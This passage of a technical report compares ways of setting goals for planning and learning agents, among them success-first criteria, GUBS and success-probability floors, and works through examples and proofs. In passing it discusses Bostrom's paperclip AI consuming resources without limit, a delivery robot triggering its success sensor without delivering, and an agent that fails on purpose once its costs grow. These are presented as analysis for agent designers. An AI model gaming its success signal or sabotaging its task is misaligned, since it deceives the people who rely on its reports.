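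Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting point. "Never enter a dead end" is also modal, because whether a state is a dead end depends on where the available actions lead. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a given environment, but that no single reward can express a truly modal task in all environments. A designer who wants to penalise dead ends directly must therefore list them again for each new map.

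Other ways of stating objectives have gaps too. A logical formula that is either true or false for each run can express a deadline, but it cannot rank three routes that are certain to reach the goal in 5, 20 and 30 steps, because it allows only two scores. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms and concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

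An aim that breaks the axioms may also not be sensible. Bowling and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, which many people doubt a single number can capture. If its owner would accept some tiny increase in risk to save an hour, then safety can be traded for time at some rate, however steep, and this trade-off gives no reason to reject continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic aims suit only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that these may be less common in practice. They add that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

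## What happens when success always comes before speed?

No single reward ranks every policy by success first and time second, because that ordering violates the continuity axiom. A planner can still optimise the ordering directly by finding the highest success probability, then comparing times among the policies that achieve it.

### Success probability on its own

Planning researchers call the simplest version MAXPROB. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discount, so its expected return is p, the probability of success. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) tested planners on more than 1,000 such problems. Some of these problems simulated an attacker breaking into a computer network. The network's owner may want to know whether the attacker can reach the customer database with probability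 above 0.01, and the number of steps the attack takes hardly matters.

Most designers care about time, at least as a tie-breaker. Three criteria put success first and break ties by time or cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch's S3P (stochastic safest and shortest path) and Kolobov and colleagues' iSSPUDE (shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty) minimise average cost over successful runs only. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) proposed MCMP (min-cost given max-prob), which also counts the cost of failed runs, up to the point where the goal is out of reach.

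Policies A and B from the discussion of large goal bonuses show the difference. They succeed equally often, but A's failures come at step 1 and B's at step 19.

| Criterion | What it compares | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXPROB | Success probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |
| S3P and iSSPUDE | Average steps in successful runs | 20 | 19 | B |
| MCMP | Average steps in all runs, until success or failure | 18.1 | 19 | A |

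A courier firm that can send a second van when the first one fails might prefer A, since an early failure leaves more time for another attempt. If the firm only cares how long customers wait for the parcels that do arrive, it should choose B. MCMP and a large enough failure penalty both rank A ahead of B.

### Solving the problem in two stages

Teichteil-Königsbuch's method first finds P*(s), the highest chance of reaching the goal from each state s. It sets P to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies

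P(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(s′)

In the second stage the planner discards every action that would lower the success probability. Among the rest, it minimises C(s), the average cost of the successful runs from s:

C(s) = the minimum over remaining actions a of Σ w(s′) × [c(s, a, s′) + C(s′)]

where w(s′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s). This weight is the chance of moving to s′ given that the run will eventually succeed. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a success probability of 0.9 and one with 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A dead end has weight zero, which keeps the cost of failure out of the calculation.

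The method takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, and its proof requires every step before the goal to have a positive cost. Kolobov and colleagues also solve iSSPUDE in two stages. For MCMP, Trevizan and colleagues use the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These numbers satisfy linear constraints because the agent must leave an ordinary state as often as it enters. The planner can find the largest possible flow into the goal, then hold it fixed while minimising the total cost. Their search methods were up to ten times as fast as the best earlier ones.

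Teichteil-Königsbuch also compared his method with planners that minimise discounted cost. In one grid, passing through a door made the goal disappear with probability 0.25, after which every move cost extra. Two routes to the goal were equally safe, and the discounting planners chose the one where failure cost less, although its successful runs cost far more. In a second grid, where the doors could close for good, they did not find the highest success probability. Moving γ closer to 1 does not help much there, because it also increases the costs that build up after a failure, and these differ between dead ends.

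### Why the agent may wait forever

With MAXPROB, delay has no cost at all. Suppose only the direct route is open and the agent can also wait at the start. Let V be its chance of success from there. The Bellman equation is

V = max{0.9, V}

where 0.9 is the value of setting off and V is the value of waiting one step. Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation. A planner that starts with the estimate V = 0 moves to 0.9 and stops at the right answer. If it starts with V = 1, it never moves, because waiting seems to preserve a certain success that no action can deliver.

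Even the right value does not guarantee a good policy. At V = 0.9, waiting and setting off have the same score, so a greedy policy, which picks any action with the highest score, may choose to wait. The same tie recurs at the next step, so the policy may keep waiting forever. No single delay lowers the chance of success, because the agent can still set off afterwards, but a policy that always waits has a success probability of zero. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives an example in which an agent could reach the goal with probability 0.95, but waiting appears just as good at every step.

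Starting from zero avoids the wrong values, but planners for large problems often need to start high. Heuristic search saves work by skipping parts of the problem that look unattractive even under an optimistic estimate, so its estimates must never be too low. Steinmetz and colleagues found that heuristic search solved more problems than the standard calculation, even when every initial estimate was 1.

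Several remedies are available:

- **Count time.** In the second stage of S3P, waiting adds a step each time, so the equation for the direct route becomes C = min{5, 1 + C}. Its only finite solution is 5, and the agent sets off.
- **Limit the budget.** If every action uses up some of a fixed budget, the agent can never return to the same state with the same budget, so the calculation has only one solution. A deadline works in this way.
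- **Remove the traps.** A method called FRET, for "find, revise, eliminate traps", searches for a policy, looks for cycles in which the agent could circle without reward, removes them and searches again. On problems with cycles, a new variant by Steinmetz and colleagues raised the number of problems solved by 32%.

A lexicographic ordering can make indefinite waiting possible again if its first objective ignores time. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) score a robot's run by its highest-cost step, to discourage hazardous moves. Once the robot has taken a step with a cost of 3, further steps with costs of 3 or less don't change its score, so it can circle indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a finite horizon.

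### Learning without a model

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a classic method for such agents, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Its usual proof relies on a discount factor below 1 to shrink errors, and MAXPROB has none. Chang and Bansal presented Quasar, a version without the discount. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of failure at 0, sets all other estimates to 0, and after each step from s to s′ applies

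Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [the maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a step size that shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action.

The estimates provably converge to the true success probabilities if the problem has no end component before the run ends. An end component is a set of states in which some policy could keep the agent forever. Without one, every policy eventually reaches either the goal or a failure.

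The assumption ensures that the longest expected time to the end of a run is finite, and the proof uses this time in place of a discount factor. If it is 20 steps, as in the two-route example, each exact round of the calculation cuts a suitably weighted error by at least a twentieth. The assumption also rules out endless waiting. Chang and Bansal note that without it, a greedy policy might cycle forever even with perfectly accurate estimates.

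A waiting action breaks the assumption, since the agent could stay at the start. The standard remedy is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. In the example, this deletes the waiting action. But merging requires knowing which moves are possible, and a learner may not know that at first. Chang and Bansal had to merge end components in three of their nine benchmark problems, and they describe learning in arbitrary environments as the most pressing next step.

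A variant that updates its estimates backwards from the end of each run got close to the right value on all nine problems. An earlier method, from *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), kept its error below 0.01 on only two of the nine within 36 hours. That method builds a model of the environment and repeatedly refines its estimates of unknown quantities, such as the smallest transition probability.

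The benchmarks are less demanding than this suggests. On six of them, the highest success probability is 1, and Quasar found it within 215 samples. Chang and Bansal's explanation for this speed assumes that every run reaches the goal whatever the agent does, so these problems hardly test whether Quasar can distinguish a safe route from a risky one. On a seventh, the highest success probability is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already very close. The other two took about 10,000 and 10 million samples.

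### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Convergence means that the agent will eventually find an optimal policy, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. A stronger guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. After N samples, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, where N depends only on ε, δ and the number of states and actions.

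Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can offer this when the aim is to eventually reach a goal. They compare two environments, which we can picture as rooms with two levers. In the first room, each pull of the left lever opens the door to the goal with probability p, and each pull of the right lever opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second room the levers are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which room it is in.

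If either the door or the trapdoor opens during training, the agent knows which lever to pull. The chance of seeing this in N pulls is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a million pulls and p = 10⁻⁹, this probability is about 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the agent has learned nothing and can only guess. If it always pulls the correct lever, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, but if it always pulls the wrong one, it never succeeds. Raising N doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises in a room with a smaller p.

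A discounted agent doesn't have this difficulty, because a wrong guess loses it almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, even always pulling the correct lever is worth only about 10⁻⁷.

Yang and colleagues show that the guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether a run has met the objective. An agent can therefore learn with this guarantee to arrive by step H, but not to arrive eventually or to avoid a dead end forever. The result is about guarantees that hold in every possible environment, so it doesn't show that learning will fail in a typical one. Knowing something about the environment can also make the guarantee possible. For example, if the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, about 300 pulls give a 95% chance of seeing one of the doors open.

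### A guarantee that depends on expected time

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) recovered the guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* by adding one number, the expected conditional distance (ECD). Despite the name, they define it as the average length of all runs, with failed runs counted as 0, so it equals p × L rather than the conditional time L. The ECD is 4.5 for the direct route and 20 for the long route.

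The designer supplies a limit ℓ, and the algorithm looks for a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best among those with an ECD of at most ℓ. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in ℓ, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The designer doesn't have to know anything about the environment, since ℓ can express how long a route they would accept. However, a limit that is too low reduces the success probability. With ℓ = 15, the best policy in the two-route example takes the long route about 68% of the time and the direct route otherwise, so it succeeds 96.8% of the time instead of always.

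The limit works because it makes late successes rare. If a policy succeeds after step H with probability x, those runs alone contribute more than x × H to its ECD, so x must be below ℓ/H. With ℓ = 20, an algorithm that ignores everything after step 2,000 loses at most one percentage point of success. The problem then has a deadline, and finite-horizon methods can solve it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), by Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, uses the same idea, with a cut-off at 2(ℓ + 1)/ε steps, for games in which an opponent tries to keep the agent from its goal.

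Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the ECD. In their example, the agent needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. Until it reaches that state, it can only guess which action is right. The ECD can be enormous even in a small problem. Suppose an agent must make ten successful moves in a row, where each move works one time in ten and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. This problem has only 11 states, but its ECD is more than 10 billion steps.

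### The last few thousand metres

Putting success first can also require a huge amount of time for almost no benefit. Freire and Delgado's Theorem 1 states that for any gain in success probability, however small, and any extra cost, however large, there is a problem in which a success-first agent accepts that cost for an even smaller gain. The proof needs only two actions. One costs 1 and succeeds with a probability just below 1. The other always succeeds, and the success-first agent chooses it however much it costs.

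Their river example, in which a walker can swim across or go on to a bridge 10,000 metres away, makes the same point. Each move in the water takes the walker one place across with probability 0.8, or one place downstream towards a waterfall with probability 0.2. Suppose the river is five places wide and the walker enters 20 places above the waterfall. The walker drowns only by drifting downstream 20 times before moving across five times, which has a probability of about one in 20 billion. Putting success first still means going to the bridge, which takes roughly two hours on foot.

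Nobody knows real probabilities to that precision, so tiny errors in the model could determine the choice. The ordering also doesn't account for risks that the model leaves out. If two routes both have p = 1 in the model, success first picks the shorter one, even if a gust of wind could make it fail, as in the drone example from Grover and colleagues.

The best argument for putting success first concerns failures that nobody can repair. A 0.1% risk of losing a robot may look acceptable on one trip if it saves 100 steps, but a robot that takes this risk on every trip has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. Losing the robot also means losing all its later deliveries, which justifies a very large but finite penalty for failure. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that even one hazardous move can be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. They consider only policies that are certain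 to complete the task, and compare costs among those. This rule is reasonable when such a policy exists, but it can't be applied when every policy carries some risk. Climbers on Everest face that situation, and Kolobov and colleagues recommended success first for them.

### Bostrom's paperclip counter

A success-first agent may also never consider its task finished. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Even after making a million, a careful AI can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, since it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. Making more paperclips slightly raises the probability that there are at least a million, and the goal includes no penalty for continuing. If the goal is exactly a million, the AI can keep recounting them and building better instruments to check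 the count. Bostrom worries that even a modest goal could lead a powerful AI to use up resources without limit.

The same thing can happen to a delivery robot that is 99% sure it has left a parcel at the right door. Suppose each check catches 90% of the remaining errors, and the robot can then correct them. The chance of an error falls from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, but never to zero, so a robot that puts success first will always check again. Using time to break ties doesn't help, because another check always raises the success probability slightly, so checking again never ties with stopping.

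One reply is to penalize effort and make success worth a finite number of steps. If success is worth 150 steps and each check takes one step, the first check is worth 1.35 steps and the second only 0.135, so the robot checks once and leaves. This works only if the penalty covers everything the designer cares about. A penalty per step would not stop an AI from ordering a thousand cameras in a single step.

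Another option is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95% sure of success. Bostrom objects that this permits extreme plans. A plan to fill the world with paperclips also passes the threshold, and the goal gives the agent no reason to choose a more modest one.

Doubt may also not have to persist. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees its current state and the run ends at the goal, so there is nothing left to check. A designer can get the same effect by defining success as a signal from a sensor at the door. The robot then has no reason to keep checking after the signal, but it may have a reason to trigger the sensor without delivering the parcel.

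In *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor (2016) suggests giving up maximisation. Her agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by its goal, and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction. With a 10% cutoff, a harmful action is at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution, so plans that hardly any human would choose remain rare. The agent will often pass over the plan with the highest success probability, and the designer still has to find a safe starting distribution.

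## Can a utility function set the exchange rate between success and time?

An agent that puts success first can accept any amount of delay for a tiny increase in its chance of success. With a fixed penalty for failure, the agent does better by failing than by completing a long enough route. Freire and Delgado proposed a compromise called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), in which more delay always lowers the agent's utility, but the total reduction is limited.

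### A limit on the cost of delay

GUBS gives every complete run a score:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal

U = u(C) if it does not

Here C is the total cost of the run, which is the number of steps in the two-route example. The cost utility u falls as C rises, but stays between a lowest value Umin and a highest value Umax. K is a fixed bonus for success, and the agent maximises the average of U.

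The utility function u(C) = e^(−0.1 × C) is 1 for a run of no steps, 0.61 for 5 steps and 0.14 for 20, and it approaches 0 as runs get longer.

Freire and Delgado prove in Theorem 6 that every successful run scores higher than every failed one if K is greater than Umax − Umin. A successful run then scores at least Umin + K, which is more than Umax, the most a failed run can score. Among successful runs, the quicker one scores higher because u falls with every step. With the exponential utility above, any K over 1 is enough.

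The theorem ranks single runs, and a policy is a gamble over many runs. A failed run goes on adding cost forever, so its C is infinite and its utility is 0. The two routes therefore score

direct: 0.9 × (e^(−0.5) + K) = 0.546 + 0.9K

long: e^(−2) + K = 0.135 + K

and the long route wins if K exceeds about 4.11. With K = 2, every success beats every failure, yet the agent still takes the direct route and fails one time in ten.

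Failed runs must score zero, because scoring them by the time they took to reach the dead end would again favour quick failures. With K = 9, an agent that entered a dead end on its first step would then score 0.90, while one that took a very long route with a 5% chance of success would score about 0.45.

### How much success the agent can give up

Theorem 7 limits the loss of success probability in any problem. Let a safer policy succeed with probability p and a riskier one with a lower probability p′, and let u run from 0 to 1. At worst, the safer policy succeeds so slowly that its cost utility is almost nothing, and it still scores at least K × p. At best, the riskier policy succeeds instantly whenever it succeeds, and scores p′ × (1 + K). The agent can therefore prefer the riskier policy only if

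p′ / p > K / (1 + K)

For a cost utility with a different range, Umax − Umin replaces the 1. The chosen policy has at least 50% of the highest available success probability when K = 1, at least 90% when K = 9, and at least 99% when K = 99.

So with K = 9, a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 never beats one that is certain to succeed, however long either takes. The table compares this with the goal bonus R and a step cost of 1, using the same four long routes.

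| Long route | R must exceed | K must exceed | K that is enough for any times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, p = 1 | 150 | 4.11 | 9 |
| 200 steps, p = 1 | 1,950 | 5.46 | 9 |
| 20 steps, p = 0.91 | 1,500 | 42.3 | 90 |
| 200 steps, p = 0.91 | 19,500 | 54.6 | 90 |

If the certain route takes a million steps, the bonus has to be nearly 10 million, but K still only has to exceed 5.46, because the total penalty for a run's steps can never exceed 1 under this utility.

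K depends on the gap in success probability, as the last two rows show. Freire and Delgado acknowledge that no single K selects the most reliable policy in every problem. But the designer can fix in advance the largest share of the success probability that the agent may give up. As with a discounted completion reward, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

### Comparing the criteria

Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, call this kind of guarantee α-strong priority. A criterion has it if, in every problem, it ranks one policy above another only when the first policy's success probability is at least α times the second's. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, a master's dissertation from the same project, works out which criteria have this property and examines whether each one ever lets an agent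 accept a tiny loss in success probability to avoid an enormous cost.

| Criterion | Guaranteed α | Can a huge saving justify a tiny loss of success? |
|---|---|---|
| MAXPROB, S3P, MCMP | 1 | No |
| Finite failure penalty | 0 | Yes |
| Discounted cost | 0 | Yes |
| GUBS | Any value the designer chooses | Yes |

If the cost utility lies between 0 and 1, guaranteeing α requires K ≥ α / (1 − α). GUBS reaches α = 1 only when the cost utility is constant, which gives the agent no incentive to finish sooner.

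The zeros in the table mean that an agent may choose a policy with no chance of success. In one of Crispino's examples, a route to the goal costs 1,000, and another action leads straight to a dead end where each step costs 1. With any discount factor below 0.999, staying in the dead end forever costs less than 1,000, so the agent chooses the dead end. Under GUBS with K above 0, the agent always prefers a policy with some chance of success to one with none.

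In another of his examples, one action costs about a million and always succeeds, while a second costs 1 and fails once in a million attempts. With u(C) = e^(−0.4 × C), a GUBS agent chooses the first action only if K is above roughly 670,000.

### Why the time already spent matters

Suppose the agent reaches the fork between the two routes after already spending C steps. Both cost utilities shrink by the factor e^(−0.1 × C), but K does not, so the long route wins if

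K > 4.11 × e^(−0.1 × C)

With K = 2, the agent takes the direct route if it arrives within 7 steps and the long route if it arrives later. A policy that depends only on the agent's position can't do this.

Whether an agent takes more risks as time passes depends on the shape of u. Under the exponential utility, a late agent becomes more careful. Each further step lowers u by less than the one before, so the agent loses little by taking the slow, safe route. If u instead fell steeply around a deadline, such as a shop's closing time, the agent would take more risks as that time approached.

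The remedy is the one used for deadlines, a larger state. Freire and Delgado add the cost spent so far to the state and give each step the reward

u(C + c) − u(C)

where c is the cost of that step, with K on arrival. When the planner adds up these rewards over a run, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave u(final cost) − u(0) + K. This is the GUBS score less a constant, so ordinary planning methods apply. In the example, the first step costs 0.095 and the twentieth only 0.014.

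This makes the problem much larger, with a copy of every state for every possible cost. The first algorithm also needed an arbitrary upper limit on cost and treated any run that exceeded it as failed, so its answers were only approximate.

### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado also tested GUBS in the river experiment they had used to study failure penalties and discount factors. The grid was 5 squares wide and 100 long. In the water, the current overrode the swimmer's move with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They used the same exponential utility as above and tried 83 values of K from 0 to 30.

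With K = 1, the agent crossed successfully more than 96% of the time under all three currents, although the theorem guarantees only 50%. It again used the bridge only under the strongest current. Under the two weaker currents, all three criteria gave much the same trade-off between success probability and average cost.

Under the strongest current, GUBS did worse, with a lower success probability for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attributed this to the attitude to risk in the exponential utility. The trade-off improved when they made the utility fall more slowly by replacing 0.1 in the exponent with values down to 0.01. A GUBS agent doesn't minimise average cost, so some loss on that measure is expected. For a designer who does care about average cost, though, the result is a warning about the choice of u.

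Two years later, Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, removed the arbitrary cost limit for exponential utilities. They showed that the expected score of a position-based policy from state s, after spending C, is

e^(−0.1 × C) × V(s) + K × P(s)

where P is the policy's success probability and V is its average cost utility from s onwards, counting only the cost still to come. Since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, V is a completion reward of 1 discounted at γ = 0.905 when each step costs 1. Exponential GUBS therefore adds a discounted completion reward to an undiscounted one worth K.

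As C grows, the discounted part shrinks until the undiscounted part dominates. Beyond some cost, the best policy stops changing and puts success first, using the discounted reward only to break ties. For the two routes with K = 2, this cost is 8 steps. The algorithm solves the success-first problem, calculates a cost beyond which that solution is guaranteed to be optimal, and works backwards from there to a cost of zero. The answer is exact when costs are whole numbers.

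They tested it with K = 1 on a harder river, where each move along the bank had a 1% chance of falling in, so no policy was certain to succeed.

| River length | Success first | GUBS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.1% success, average cost 47.8 | 91.7% success, average cost 38.7 |
| 100 | 96.1% success, average cost 94.0 | 95.9% success, average cost 61.6 |

On the longer river, the agent's probability of success fell by 0.2 percentage points, and its successful crossings took about a third less time. Freire and Delgado designed GUBS to find this kind of trade-off, though they built both rivers themselves.

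Storing a separate plan for every cost level takes a lot of memory. Freire and colleagues found that most of the levels were unnecessary. When they let the plan change at only five well-chosen costs, its score was very close to the best possible on both rivers.

### Larger problems

The exact algorithm still must sweep every state. Crispino's dissertation adds a heuristic search, eGUBS-AO*, which can skip parts of the problem. It can be faster when a good heuristic is available or there are very many states. Otherwise, the full sweep may be better.

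In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (2024), Crispino, Freire and Delgado gave up exactness to let an agent plan as it goes. Before each move, the agent simulates 100 runs from its current position, scores each one by GUBS and takes the action with the best average score. They tested this on three small versions of each of three problems: the river, a grid where a robot may vanish, and a road network where a car may get a flat tyre.

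The car reached its destination about as often as under the best policy. Success rates were further from the best on the other two problems, the robot and the river. The agent still chose the best first action at least as often as any other in 6 of 9 settings for the robot and 8 of 9 for the river. Scores fell further behind the optimum as the problems grew, which is a weakness in a method meant for problems too large to solve exactly.

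### What the designer still has to choose

K guarantees a fraction of the best available success probability rather than a particular probability. K = 19 guarantees 95% of the best, so it may not be enough for a delivery robot that must succeed 95% of the time. If the best available probability is 0.96, the robot might succeed with probability 0.912. The guarantee can also be far too conservative, as the river results at K = 1 show. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel similarly object that failure penalties give an operator only implicit control of the trade-off. A designer with a definite probability in mind may prefer to set it directly.

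The choice of u also determines the agent's attitude to risk. Freire and Delgado called the exponential utility risk-averse, but Freire and colleagues later classed it as risk-prone, which is correct for time. The earlier policy that takes either 1 step or 41 with equal probability has an average cost utility of 0.46, against 0.14 for the policy that always takes 20. With K = 9, the agent would give up about 3.4 percentage points of success probability to switch to the variable policy, even though it is slower on average.

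The number 0.1 in the exponent matters as much as K. With K = 2, the agent takes the direct route, but changing 0.1 to 0.001 makes it take the long one. The guarantee from Theorem 7 still holds after such changes, but the agent's choice of policy can change, so the designer still has to do some tuning to the length of the task.

Freire and colleagues say that K and u must both come from the user the agent acts for. One way to obtain them is to ask the user about gambles. Let each step be a minute and K be 9. The exponential utility then implies that the user would give up 4.9 percentage points of success probability to cut a guaranteed 20-minute journey to 5 minutes, but only 1.5 points to cut a guaranteed 200-minute journey to 20. Most people would presumably give up more to save three hours than to save a quarter of an hour, so they need a different u.

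A bounded utility function cannot subtract the same amount for every step forever, because the total would eventually exceed any bound. It can do so for the first M steps if u falls linearly from 1 to 0 over those steps and then stays at 0. Multiplying every score by M gives the familiar penalty of 1 per step, with a goal bonus of K × M and a cut-off at M steps. The long route scores higher when K × M + M exceeds 155, the same threshold as for a training cut-off. The designer has to choose an M longer than any journey worth making, because the agent has no reason to hurry after M steps.

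## Can a required success probability replace tuned weights?

A designer who needs at least 95% of runs to succeed can state that figure and let the planner find the weights. Planners handle such requirements with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent minimises one quantity, such as average time, while keeping others within set limits. Here, the success probability p must be at least p_min.

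Suppose the planner minimises the average number of steps over all runs, and failed runs stop at the dead end. Suppose it may also choose between the two routes at random. If it takes the direct route with probability x, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1x and averages 20 − 15x steps. If the success probability must be at least 0.95, x can be at most 0.5, so the best plan is to take each route with probability 0.5, which averages 12.5 steps.

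### How a multiplier finds the weight

Many algorithms reach this answer with a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which puts a price on falling short of the floor. For a given μ, the planner minimises

average steps + μ × (p_min − p)

Since μ × p_min is the same for every policy, this is the familiar step cost of 1 with a goal bonus of μ. But now the algorithm adjusts the bonus, and the designer doesn't have to guess it. After each round of planning it applies

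μ ← max{0, μ + η × (p_min − p)}

where η is a step size. With η = 100 and μ starting at 0, the planner first picks the direct route, falls short of the floor by 0.05 and raises μ by 5. It does the same in every round until μ reaches 150, the threshold found earlier for the goal bonus. After that it alternates between the two routes while μ hovers around 150, so it uses each route half the time.

If the long route takes 200 steps, the same procedure raises μ to about 1,950, and the designer changes nothing.

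### Cheap failures

A floor does not stop the planner from profiting when failures are quick. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example with two routes. The safe one always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky one reaches it with probability 0.4, at a cost of 25. Otherwise it hits a dead end after a cost of 5 and incurs a failure penalty of 10. Its average cost is

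0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

A planner that minimises average cost therefore takes the risky route, although it fails more often and costs more when it succeeds.

Adding a floor of 0.7 on the success probability only partly corrects the mistake. The planner now chooses each route half the time, which gives a success probability of exactly 0.7 and an average cost of 19.5. Its successful runs cost 21.4 on average, so the safe route still succeeds more often, and at a lower average cost when it does. Raising the penalty above about 11.7 makes the planner take the safe route, but the floor then has no effect.

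On a larger problem with 1,302 states, the penalty again determined how safe the agent was. With a penalty of 100, the planner always reached the goal, however low the floor. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time when the floor was only 0.15.

### Counting only successful runs

Roche and colleagues respond by minimising L, the average cost of successful runs, while keeping the success probability at or above the floor. This is the success-floor aim from the start of the report, with general costs instead of steps. If the floor equals the highest achievable success probability, the result is S3P, which maximises success probability first and then minimises L.

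Their reason for ignoring the time spent on failed attempts is practical. If a firefighting drone crashes ten seconds after take-off, those ten seconds did nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares how many drones arrive and how soon. The argument is weaker for a firm whose failed deliveries tie up vans and drivers, since it pays for that time too.

Standard constrained planners can't minimise L because it is a ratio, not an expected sum. L equals V / p, where V is the average cost with failed runs counted as 0. V is 4.5 for the direct route and 20 for the long one.

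Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967, replaces the ratio with a series of simpler problems. The planner guesses a value λ for the lowest possible L and finds an allowed policy that minimizes V − λ × p. If the minimum is negative, that policy has an L below λ, and its L becomes the next guess. If the minimum is zero, no allowed policy has an L below λ.

With a floor of 0.95 and a first guess of λ = 20, the best allowed policy is the fair coin. It has V = 12.25 and p = 0.95, so V − λp = 12.25 − 19 = −6.75. The next guess for λ is 12.25 / 0.95, or about 12.9. The fair coin is again the best allowed policy, and V − λp is now zero, so the planner stops.

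Each of these simpler problems still has a floor on the success probability p, which the planner handles with a multiplier μ. It minimises V − Λ × p, where Λ = λ + μ. A run then scores its cost minus Λ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and lower scores are better. In the example, the two routes tie at Λ = 155 rather than the earlier 150, because the steps of failed runs no longer count.

The planner searches for the μ at which the preferred policy switches from one below the floor to one above it. If neither meets the floor exactly, it mixes the two, choosing the less reliable one with probability

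(p_high − p_min) / (p_high − p_low)

For the two routes this is (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Roche and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most two policies is always enough, and that the agent needs to choose between them at random only once, before it sets out.

### Why the best plan depends on the cost so far

The policies in that mixture may have to depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. Roche and colleagues show this with an agent that has two ways to attempt a task. The careful attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent can try again if it fails. The gamble costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but failure leaves the agent in a dead end.

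Suppose the required success probability is 0.8. An agent that makes up to seven careful attempts and then gambles succeeds about 81% of the time, and its successful runs have an average cost of 24.3. If the agent can't take its accumulated cost into account, its best option is to gamble with probability 1/11 on every turn, which raises that average to 26.0. Choosing one method at random at the start and sticking to it raises the average to 31.6.

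The agent switches methods because a successful run scores Λ minus its accumulated cost, so success is worth less after each failed attempt. Early on, the agent has a lot to lose from a dead end, so it tries the careful method again. Later it has less to lose, and a quick gamble becomes the better choice. Roche and colleagues prove that the agent needs only the current state and the cost so far to choose its next action.

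Once the agent has spent more than Λ, a success would raise the score above the 0 that a failure gets, so the agent does better by failing on purpose. In the two-route example, an agent delayed by more than 155 steps would prefer a dead end to the goal, because a very late arrival raises the average and a failure is not counted in it. Few operators would want this behavior. The floor limits how often it can happen but does not rule it out.

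To find the policy, the planner adds the cost so far to the state, as under GUBS, and works backwards from a budget B, as it does from a deadline. Costs must be whole numbers, and a run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure. A budget no higher than Λ also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because any run whose cost exceeds Λ has already failed.

The operator chooses the budget, and it matters as much as the floor. In the two-route example, setting B = 15 makes the long route impossible, so no policy can reach 95%. A larger budget takes more computing time and memory because the number of states grows in proportion to it. The solution is optimal only among policies that stay within the budget.

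### Sixteen test problems

Roche and colleagues tested their planner on 16 instances of two standard problems. Nine were versions of Triangle Tireworld, where a car crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre on any move. The short route runs through the interior, which has few or no spare tyres, and the long route follows the edge, where spares are available. The other seven were versions of Freire and Delgado's river problem.

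They ran each instance with 20 evenly spaced floors and measured how far the cost of successful runs fell below the cost under S3P. For comparison, they ran a constrained planner that minimised average cost over all runs, with a penalty for failure included in the cost. They tried penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the best result for each floor. The table gives the range across instances.

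| Problem | Instances | Average saving, conditional cost | Largest saving, conditional cost | Average saving, failure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 9 | 10% to 23% | 28% to 60% | 0% to 7% |
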